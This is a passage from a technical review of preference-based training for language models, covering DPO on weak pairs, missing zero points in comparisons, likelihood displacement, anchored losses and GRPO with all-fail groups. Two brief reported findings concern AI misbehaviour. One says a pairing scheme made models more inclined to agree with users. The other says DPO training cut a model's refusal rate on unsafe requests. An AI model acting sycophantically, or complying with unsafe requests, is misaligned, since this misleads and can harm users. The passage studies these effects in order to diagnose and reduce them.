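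The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap between chosen and rejected responses about constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in quality and in the gap were not equally large, but improving the chosen responses still helped more after adjusting for this. Each one-point increase in the chosen response's reward model score raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each one-point increase in the gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9.

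However, the same experiments show that a model can learn from low-quality pairs. The researchers ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. Tülu's win rate rose from 12.7% to 25.8% when they trained it to prefer the second-worst response to the worst, using prompts from a large public dataset. It also improved on three of the other four benchmarks. Replacing the second-worst response with the best raised the win rate to 36.5%. On a smaller dataset, the low-quality pairs raised the win rate only to 15.2%, and the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.5. These low-ranked responses were not necessarily worse than Tülu's own, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

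Pan and colleagues' theory also leaves room for learning from weak pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two sources, with probabilities π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × [π_w(*y*) / π_l(*y*)]^(1/β)

Suppose we sort answers only into right and wrong. The student is right 80% of the time, the source of chosen responses 60% and the source of rejected responses 40%. With β = 1, the weight on right answers becomes 0.8 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.2 and the weight on wrong answers 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.13, so the student ends up right 90% of the time, even though it learned from two sources that are both worse than it is. With β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power and predicts almost perfect accuracy. The same exponent could explain why a small difference in headings had such an extreme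 effect.

If the rejected responses instead come from the student itself, they are right 80% of the time, and with β = 1 the student falls to 60%, the accuracy of the chosen source. A real model, Llama 3.1 8B, also got worse in the control where it learned to prefer a smaller model's answers to its own.

Pan and colleagues also analysed training in which the rejected responses keep coming from the current policy, and proved that for small β it is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Their experimental results were consistent with this, with win rates of 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning. The quality of the chosen responses therefore limits what the model can learn here. A developer who has only poor responses should take the rejected ones from a source that is worse than the chosen source, not simply from the model in training.

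Another of their theorems states that an update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This would rule out improvement beyond the training data, but it holds only if training on one response has no effect on others. Language models use the same parameters for every response, so training on one can affect the rest. The model that produced 81 headings, for example, had never seen more than three in a training response.

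The findings about the gap may also agree. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that widening the gap stops helping once it is large enough, and Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps beyond that point. We can't check this directly because the two studies measured gaps with different judges on different scales. They still disagree about whether chosen quality matters once it exceeds the student's own. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain this disagreement. Pan and colleagues found the largest effects of chosen quality on AlpacaEval 2 and smaller ones, usually one to three points, on mathematics and general knowledge, while *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* averaged results over 11 tests.

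The rejected response may matter more than Pan and colleagues suggest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and built 21 datasets from different parts of the score range. DPO worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the average.

### Later tests and use in released models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, repeated the test on mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from s1-7B to solutions from s1-3B, both weaker models, without checking any answers. Nemotron-8B improved about as much as it did when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which automatic checks and an AI judge had sorted into right and wrong. Training it to imitate s1-7B's solutions instead made it worse.

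They also compared pairs that differed in which answers were correct, all written by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The base model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Every combination improved it:

- Right-over-wrong pairs did best, at 73.0%.
- Wrong-over-wrong pairs did worst, at 71.9%.
- Right-over-right and wrong-over-right pairs were in between.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That could explain gains from pairs of two right or two wrong answers, because one solution may still reason better than the other. It is harder to explain why preferring wrong answers to right ones should help, unless some of the gain comes from any DPO training on solutions like these. Like Yao and colleagues' results, these lack a control trained on randomly ordered pairs. Without that control, a gain of 0.8 points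 from pairs of wrong answers is weak evidence that the model learned anything from their order.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) applied the approach to search agents and to reasoning. In most of its pairs both answers were wrong, and 17.6% to 23.6% contained exactly one correct answer. In those pairs, the correct answer came from the larger model 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search and about two-thirds of the time for reasoning. Nobody knows how often the larger model's answer was less wrong in the other pairs. Training on pairs from one family of search models lowered the score of a stronger student, Qwen3-8B, by 1.3 points.

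The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with an existing preference dataset, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points, while training on single-pair data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Three of six other small models also got worse when trained to prefer Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's.

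Curci and colleagues blame habits that distinguish one model from the other regardless of quality. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, then finds the chosen response with probability

1/2 + (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 75%

More data from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut. When the pairs come from many models, the one that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the chosen response less reliably. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original dataset the chosen response was longer in 55%. For one pair of models, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected answers to arithmetic problems almost perfectly. When the responses came from nine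 models, without a judge, three of four students improved more than with a single pair of models, but all four gained less than with the original data.

This tests labelling pairs by model size more than it tests learning from weak responses, because many of the chosen responses came from models much stronger than the students. It also doesn't explain why single pairs worked so well for Tülu. In that experiment the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so preferring longer responses would not have been a useful shortcut. But length can't be the whole explanation, because training on pairs from OLMo 2 models worked poorly even though the chosen response was not usually longer.

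Developers have already used the method in released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models whose reasoning versions were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs with a large contrast in quality, then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the models more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, so the method worked here without weak chosen responses. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo team found that these pairs and pairs ranked by an AI judge complement each other.

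These pairs can also have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that Olmo 3's pairing can make a model more inclined to agree with users, even though the training data is neutral in this respect. Swapping the two models, so that the smaller one supplies the chosen responses, largely removes the effect. Before training, a developer could test both models for sycophancy and safety, and look for traits on which the model supplying the chosen responses is worse.

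## What do comparisons fail to tell the learner?

The model that learned to prefer three bold headings to two, and then wrote 81, had learned that more headings were better but not when to stop. Similarly, comparing two failed outputs can show which is better, but not that both failed.

### The missing zero point

Suppose we add the same number *c* to the latent quality of every output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring A to B becomes

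1 / (1 + exp([*q*(B) + *c*] − [*q*(A) + *c*])) = 1 / (1 + exp(*q*(B) − *q*(A)))

The two *c*'s cancel, so a batch of poor answers and a batch of excellent ones with the same gaps between scores produce the same votes, however many people vote. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons therefore determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ between prompts, and an answer that scores 3 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

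Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two reward functions can imply the same comparisons and the same best policy but differ in how much they imply people value the outputs. This difference matters when a system is allowed to decline to answer.

No number of comparisons between drafts can tell the learner whether the better one is good enough to use. Suppose a clinic's assistant drafts two replies to a patient and can either send one or pass the question to a nurse. Sending a useful reply earns 1 point, sending a bad one loses 3, and passing the question on scores 0. If the better draft is useful with probability *p*, sending it earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A reward model trained on comparisons scores the better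 draft 1 unit higher, meaning that people prefer it 73% of the time. That gap is consistent with drafts that are useful 88% and 73% of the time, where sending the better one gains 0.52 points on average. It is also consistent with drafts that are useful 27% and 12% of the time, where sending the better one loses 1.92 points on average.

### Letting judges reject both

A developer can supply the missing zero by letting judges choose neither output. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "neither" as a third option with a fixed score of 0, so that an output is acceptable if its score *R* is above 0. The probabilities are

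P(A) = exp(*R*(A)) / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

The training loss is −log P(the judge's choice), which is small when the reward model gave that choice a high probability. Judges reject both of the clinic's drafts 9% of the time if the drafts have scores of 2 and 1, and 67% of the time if the scores are −1 and −2. Judges who choose a draft pick the better one 73% of the time in both cases, so only the rejection rate distinguishes the two cases.

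Discarding rejections shifts the zero point of the scores. If a developer discards 90% of the rejections, every score rises by log 10, or about 2.3, so a draft that should score −1 gets 1.3. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the predecessor of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also had a "Neither response is valid" label, but according to Rho and Lee its developers used it only to remove bad pairs.

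*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to people's votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of 0 and keeps ordinary ties as a separate outcome, so a model's score reflects its absolute quality as well as its rank. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie, and so loses the information about absolute quality.

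The zero point can drift when judges become stricter, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did. Because the drift was similar across models, Chen and colleagues could estimate each month's change from votes on other models and subtract it. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Repeating some old pairs in each round would also help correct for drift, as it does for ratings.

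A zero point is also less reliable when a system picks the best of many attempts. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for human judges. On 1,000 test prompts, the reward model wrongly accepted 104 outputs when it scored one attempt per prompt and 210 when it picked the best of 32. With more attempts, at least one bad output is more likely to get a mistakenly high score. If 95% of attempts at a hard prompt score below 0, the chance that at least one of 32 scores above 0 is 81%.

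Their remedy is to raise the threshold τ with the number of attempts *N*, so that

*F*(τ)^*N* = *F*(0)

where *F*(τ) is the share of attempts at hard prompts that score below τ. In the example, an output would have to beat 99.84% of such attempts. With higher thresholds and up to two batches of 16 attempts, wrong acceptances fell to 63, while average quality on a scale from −1 to 1 fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

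### When both responses become less likely

DPO has the same limitation, because its loss depends only on a difference. Let

*r*(*y*) = β log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

measure how much more likely response *y* has become since training began. DPO minimises

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). In words, the loss falls whenever the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%. The loss improves, although 29 percentage points of probability have gone to responses that no judge compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of chosen responses *likelihood displacement*.

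Training on a comparison can make the preferred response less likely too, especially when the two responses are similar, because a change to the model that makes one less likely tends to affect the other. In a simplified version of the paper's explanation, a model represents each answer by how strongly it says no: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards "Yes". A unit step changes each answer's log-score by its number times −1, so "No" loses 1, "Never" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 1. If the model started with 60% "No", 30% "Never" and 10% "Yes", it ends with 41%, 8% and 51%. It now favours "No" over "Never" more strongly than before, but its most common answer is "Yes".

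Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that gained most were mainly variants such as "yes".

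In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses labelled by AI models. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly contrasted one good response with another. Training only on pairs of two harmful responses also lowered the refusal rate. Those pairs resemble the comparisons between failures that a developer collects early in training.

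If the chosen response is itself poor, a fall in its probability may be good, as long as a better response becomes more likely instead. In mathematics this seldom happens, because few of the possible answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) offers this as one reason why several studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in the chosen response's probability to a small number of outlying words or word fragments.

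Developers can remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues used the model's internal representations to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. But a developer whose early outputs all look alike might have few pairs left after this filter. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and introducing them through a curriculum. On Llama-3-8B, this worked better than two methods that add a term to the DPO loss to keep chosen responses likely.

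### Losses with an anchor

Another solution is to give the loss a fixed point, or anchor, so that the loss depends on whether each response becomes more or less likely. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such losses for pairs, APO-zero and APO-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each response, not pairs.

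| Method | Loss in symbols | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) | Widens the gap, even if both responses become less likely |
| DPO with imitation | DPO loss − α log π(chosen) | Widens the gap and pushes the chosen response up |
| APO-zero | −σ(*r*(chosen)) + σ(*r*(rejected)) | Makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely |
| APO-down | σ(*r*(chosen)) − σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) | Makes both less likely, the rejected one more so |
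| KTO, output labelled good | λ_good [1 − σ(*r* − *z*)] | Raises the output relative to the policy's average change |
| KTO, output labelled bad | λ_bad [1 − σ(*z* − *r*)] | Lowers the output relative to the policy's average change |

In KTO, *z* measures how far the policy has moved, on average, from its starting point, and the λ's weight the two kinds of label. In the imitation loss, α weights the added term.

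APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than what the policy usually writes, and APO-down suits worse ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only AI judgments. In one dataset, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama. In another, the chosen responses were Llama's own, lightly revised by GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the average change in score over 18 checkpoints of a single training run, on two versions of a benchmark of difficult questions.

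| Chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | −0.7, +2.9 | −2.0, +1.3 | +0.6, +3.5 |
| Revised by GPT-4-turbo | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 | −5.2, −3.6 |

The right choice of loss therefore depends on a fact that the preference pairs don't contain. Early in training, the pairs usually consist of the model's own responses, and the evidence for such pairs from Llama was mixed. APO-zero produced the best single checkpoint on both versions of the benchmark, but APO-down had the better average.

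Training and deployment also need different zero points for separating good outputs from bad. A policy whose programs usually crash should learn to write more like a program that runs but double-books a doctor, even though the clinic would find that program unacceptable. For training, the chosen output should be better than the policy's usual work, which a developer can check by having judges compare some chosen outputs with fresh samples from the policy. Whether to show an output to a user depends on the user's own standard, and a "both are bad" label can record that neither output meets it.

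KTO can learn from very few good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train Llama-7B on data derived from human preferences, discarding 90% of the good examples to leave one for every ten bad ones. They weighted each good example 13.33 times as heavily as a bad one, and GPT-4 still judged the model better than the one trained with DPO. The reference point *z* also helped. In a separate experiment with another model, KTO scored 53.5% on grade-school arithmetic with *z* and 49.5% without it, while DPO scored 40.0%.

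These results don't show that KTO works when every output is bad. The "good" examples were the chosen responses from preference pairs, so applying the same conversion to two failures would label one of them good. If people honestly label every output bad, KTO can only make those outputs less likely, and giving good examples more weight won't help because there are none. Absolute labels therefore have the same problem as ratings when every output gets the lowest score.

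### When the opponent always wins

Comparisons can also give nearly every output the lowest score. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that search the web and write research reports, using scores from an AI judge. At first, the judge marked each report separately, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. Roughly half the scores were about 1, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. The researchers then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger teacher model and record a win, tie or loss. Early in training, the agent lost nearly every comparison, so almost all its scores were 0.

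When a model's outputs are compared with an opponent of fixed quality, the opponent acts like the threshold for a thumbs up. The further the opponent is ahead in latent quality, the less information each comparison carries.

| Opponent's lead | Chance of beating it | Information per comparison | Chance that eight attempts all lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 8% |
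| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 36% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 68% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 95% |

Comparing each of the two bad essays from the earlier example with a reference essay of quality 0 would take about 1,660 judgments, as many as thumbs-up ratings did. Comparing the two essays with each other takes 20.

Xie and colleagues kept a reference report but stopped recording only who won. The judge now saw both reports and gave each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The researchers combined the marks into weighted totals *J* and calculated

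score = *J*(agent) / (*J*(agent) + *J*(reference))

Scores of at least 0.5 earned a reward of 1, and scores down to 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425 earned 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. If the reference report totals 0.80, an agent's report that totals 0.72 scores 0.474 and earns 0.5, while one that totals 0.60 scores 0.429 and earns 0.25. Previously, both reports would have counted as losses.

The revised score still gives 0 to any report with less than 74% of the reference's total. Reinforcement learning with this score substantially improved the agent's reports, probably partly because the agent had already learned from a teacher's demonstrations and its reports were close enough to the reference to score above 0. The researchers changed both the fineness of the scale and how the judge saw the reports, and they didn't run the full training with each scoring method, so we can't tell how much each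 change contributed.

A developer can instead compare each output with one of similar quality, such as another attempt by the same policy or an output from an earlier version of it. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives an error bound for reward models that grows as comparisons become one-sided, and recommends comparing outputs that are close in quality.

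Earlier versions of a model may be especially useful opponents in comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, the gap between two versions of a model acts as if it were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model implies. A vote between two versions therefore carries about 1.9 times as much information as a vote against an equally strong but unrelated model. In simulations based on those votes, 1,000 direct comparisons estimated a new version's win rate over the old one with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. The error was 3.0 points when the same number of votes went to unrelated opponents and the analysis ignored this effect.

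Comparing the policy's outputs with others of similar quality reveals little about how far the policy is from a user's standard. To measure that distance, a developer can add an output whose quality falls between the two. Measuring a gap of 5 units directly takes about 2.6 times as many comparisons as measuring it in two steps of 2.5.

### Failures of different kinds

Some poor outputs are hard to rank because they are bad in different ways. Suppose one program prints a clear timetable that puts a doctor in two rooms at once, while another schedules everyone correctly but prints the result as an unreadable string of codes. If judges split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives both programs the same latent quality, and the learner can't tell from it that the first has the better format and the second has the better schedule.

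An even split can also mean that judges have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers people give only because the task demands them, and recommends excluding such answers or giving them less weight. Asking the same judges again later helps to tell whether they disagree or have no preference, because judges who care about different things should repeat their choices, while judges with no preference will often switch. Allowing ties also helps. Suppose judges would choose A 30% of the time, B 10% and a tie 60%. If they have to pick one and settle ties at random, the result is 60% to 40%, so a three-to-one preference looks like three to two. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that such forced choices distort a reward model's estimate of how strong preferences are.

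Mixed criteria can even produce preferences that no set of latent qualities can explain. Suppose three equal groups of judges care about correctness, readability and speed, and rank three programs as follows:

- Correctness: A, B, C
- Readability: B, C, A
- Speed: C, A, B

Two-thirds of the judges prefer program A to program B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data finds the scores that bring the model's predictions closest to the real preferences, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Pairs that appear more often get more weight. If all three pairs are equally common, the programs get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer never compares C with A, the model predicts that 80% of judges will prefer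 A to C, although two-thirds prefer C. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

More data doesn't fix this. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, predicted preferences were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when no latent qualities could explain the data, and by 2.8 points when some could.

Their theory also implies that the Bradley-Terry model is appropriate if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources. The latent quality of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Pairs made by editing the rejected response into the chosen one can badly violate this condition. Yet D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best results from such pairs, so a poor fit doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from learning.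 An advantage of editing is that it leaves few irrelevant differences between the two responses.

Xie and colleagues had less success with pairs that differed in many ways. They tried DPO on pairs of research reports ranked by the AI judge's scores, but training was unstable and the reports didn't improve. They suspect that one report may have better coverage while the other has better organisation or evidence, and that a small difference in total score may not reflect a real difference in quality.

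A developer can avoid some of this by asking judges to rate content and form separately, then choosing how to weight them. Suppose the unreadable timetable program is 2 units better in content and 2 units worse in form. With 70% of the weight on content, its overall score is higher by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 units. If the developer can easily fix the formatting with another program, content should get nearly all the weight.

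## What happens in training when every attempt gets the same score?

Many developers now train models on scores for the models' own attempts instead of on preference pairs. *Group-relative training* samples several attempts at each task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The standard method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The scores usually come from a *verifier*, an automatic check that marks an answer right or wrong, so every attempt at a hard task may score zero.

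### One training step

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, set out how GRPO works. The policy makes *G* attempts at a task, and each attempt *i* gets a score *r*ᵢ. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The result is the attempt's advantage. Leaving out some refinements, the algorithm then moves the policy's parameters along

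(1/*G*) Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(attempt *i*)

so attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative ones become less likely.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.331 raises the success's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65 and lowers each failure's from −0.125 to −0.38. If all eight fail, the numerator is zero for every attempt and so is the standard deviation, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *TRCA* (2026) instead sets the advantages of such a group directly to zero, so that rounding errors can't grow into an update.

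The eight failures therefore have no effect on the policy. Other tasks in the same batch can still improve the policy, which may eventually help with this task. A group in which every attempt succeeds also produces no update, but in that case the model can already do the task.

### The chance of a useful group

A group is useful only if it is mixed, with at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *G* succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

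P(mixed) = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide which tasks are too hard for ordinary group-relative training. For at least half the groups to contain a success, the success rate has to be about 8.3% with eight attempts per group, or 1.1% with 64.

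Larger groups don't reduce the average number of attempts needed per success. If a model has a 1% success rate on a task, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one success. Eight attempts at each of eight such tasks have the same chance. A larger group makes sense when the developer wants the model to learn a particular task, or has few tasks to choose from.

Long tasks are especially likely to produce all-fail groups, because the chances of failing at each step compound. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which the model must choose correctly at every step. If it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it completes a ten-step task once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a developer should expect to sample about 128 groups of eight attempts before seeing a success.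 For a 20-step task, the developer should expect to sample about 131,000 groups.

### How much training is lost

All-fail groups are common when small models train on mathematics. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with 16 attempts per question and an automatic verifier. Every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training, and in about 35% at the end. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the questions in a standard training set.

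Zhang, Han and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at many checkpoints during training. At each one they recorded the share of all-fail tasks and each version's test score relative to the better of the two. The correlation was −0.86, so the version with more all-fail tasks tended to score lower. This doesn't show how much the all-fail tasks lowered its score, because a better model naturally fails fewer tasks. The checkpoints also came from only two versions of the method, so they were not independent tests.

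### More attempts and more weight for hard tasks

A developer can move attempts from easy tasks to hard ones, which avoids having to change the tasks by, for example, adding hints. AERO, a method proposed by Zhang, Han and colleagues, starts with eight attempts at each task. Tasks with no success get two more attempts at a time, until an attempt succeeds or the shared budget runs out. This raised the number of tasks with at least one success by 26%. AERO also trains on fewer attempts per task, about 4.6 on average instead of 16. Overall, it cut computation by about 48% and matched or slightly improved on GRPO's accuracy.

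For tasks that still have no success, AERO replaces the observed success rate with a cautious estimate, (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). After eight failures the estimate is 10%, so each failure's score falls below it and every failure gets the same negative advantage. The policy now changes, but the training signal doesn't show which failure was closest to succeeding. Luo and colleagues point out that when training makes a wrong word less likely, the probability it loses goes to other words in proportion to how likely they already were, whether or not they are right.

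Moradi Kalarde and colleagues allocate attempts one at a time, based on how difficult each question has proved so far. In their example, four questions share 16 attempts. Two questions produce both right and wrong answers within two attempts each, which leaves five and seven attempts for the other two. The researchers report that their method consistently outperforms GRPO with the same total number of attempts.

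A developer can also give more weight to rare successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average success rate, while the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed to raise the average logarithm of the success rate. By that measure, going from 1% to 2% on one task counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. The method divides each score's difference from the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation, so a lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of 7 instead of 2.65. The paper reports that sampling from the trained models was up to 20 times as efficient as with GRPO. Like GRPO, this method makes no update when every attempt fails.

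Giving rare successes extra weight also magnifies lucky guesses. With right-or-wrong scores, GRPO gives each success an advantage of √(failures/successes), so a lone success among 16 attempts gets 3.87, compared with 1 when half succeed. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that the model may have guessed that answer. On a question with four options, guessing alone should produce about four correct answers in 16. Their alternative gives every success the same weight and scales the failures to balance. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight automatically scored mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. On MATH-500, where guessing is harder, the alternative scored 53.6%, compared with 56.6% for GRPO.

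Luo and colleagues keep successes from earlier in training. When every current attempt at a task fails, they show the model a stored success and train it to choose similar words without seeing that success. Their full method averaged 9.5 points above GRPO across five benchmarks, though it includes several other changes. The store helps only with tasks the model has solved at least once.

### Ranking the attempts

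If a judge can tell that some failed attempts are better than others, ranking the attempts gives them different scores again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *ArenaRL* for travel plans, research reports and other open-ended work, using the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. The judge compared two attempts at a time, in both orders, and scored each on its reasoning, tool use and final answer.

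Comparing every pair in a group of *N* attempts takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the researchers tried tournaments that need fewer. In their preferred design, the policy produces one of the attempts, the anchor, by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares every other attempt with it. These *N* − 1 results determine the seeding for a knockout tournament, so that the strongest attempts don't meet in the early rounds. The knockout takes another *N* − 1 comparisons. Attempts eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores.

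The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each design, using groups of eight. Two AI judges compared its travel plans with reference plans from stronger models. The model won 16.4% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning.

| How the judge ranked eight attempts | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt against the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
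| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, using half the resources. With 16 attempts, it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120.

To turn the ranking into rewards, ArenaRL numbers the attempts from 0 for the best to *N* − 1 for the worst and sets

reward = 1 − rank / (*N* − 1)

It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. For eight attempts, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

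With groups of 16, the win rate on travel plans reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores from the same judge stayed at 16.4%. On research reports, the rates were 64.3% and 25.2%. AI verdicts matched human verdicts 73.9% of the time. The comparison with GRPO was not quite equal, because GRPO's judge was given only the final answers.

A follow-up paper, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), includes a fairer test. Starting from the same model as GRPO, a method that compared every pair of final answers, without using the reasoning, reached 32.2% on travel plans. Comparisons therefore helped considerably even when the judge was given no more information than GRPO's judge.

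ArenaFlow also has the judge identify the steps that decided each comparison and any strategy worth reusing. A decisive step in an attempt with a positive advantage gets up to twice that advantage. The model receives the useful strategies as advice on later tasks. ArenaFlow's win rate on travel plans was 55.4%, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL, when both started without demonstrations. ArenaFlow's rate fell to 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps and to 41.2% without the stored strategies. Three human experts labelled 200 comparisons, and the judge's choice of decisive steps matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 79.5 out of 100.

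These methods need many judgments. For eight groups of 16 attempts, ArenaRL called the judge 240 times and ArenaFlow 248 times, compared with 128 for GRPO and 960 for comparing every pair. Over ArenaFlow's 120 training steps, 240 comparisons a step add up to 28,800. If a person needed five minutes to compare two travel plans, those comparisons would take 2,400 hours. A developer who wants people's judgments would probably have to train a reward model on a smaller number of them and use it to run the tournaments.

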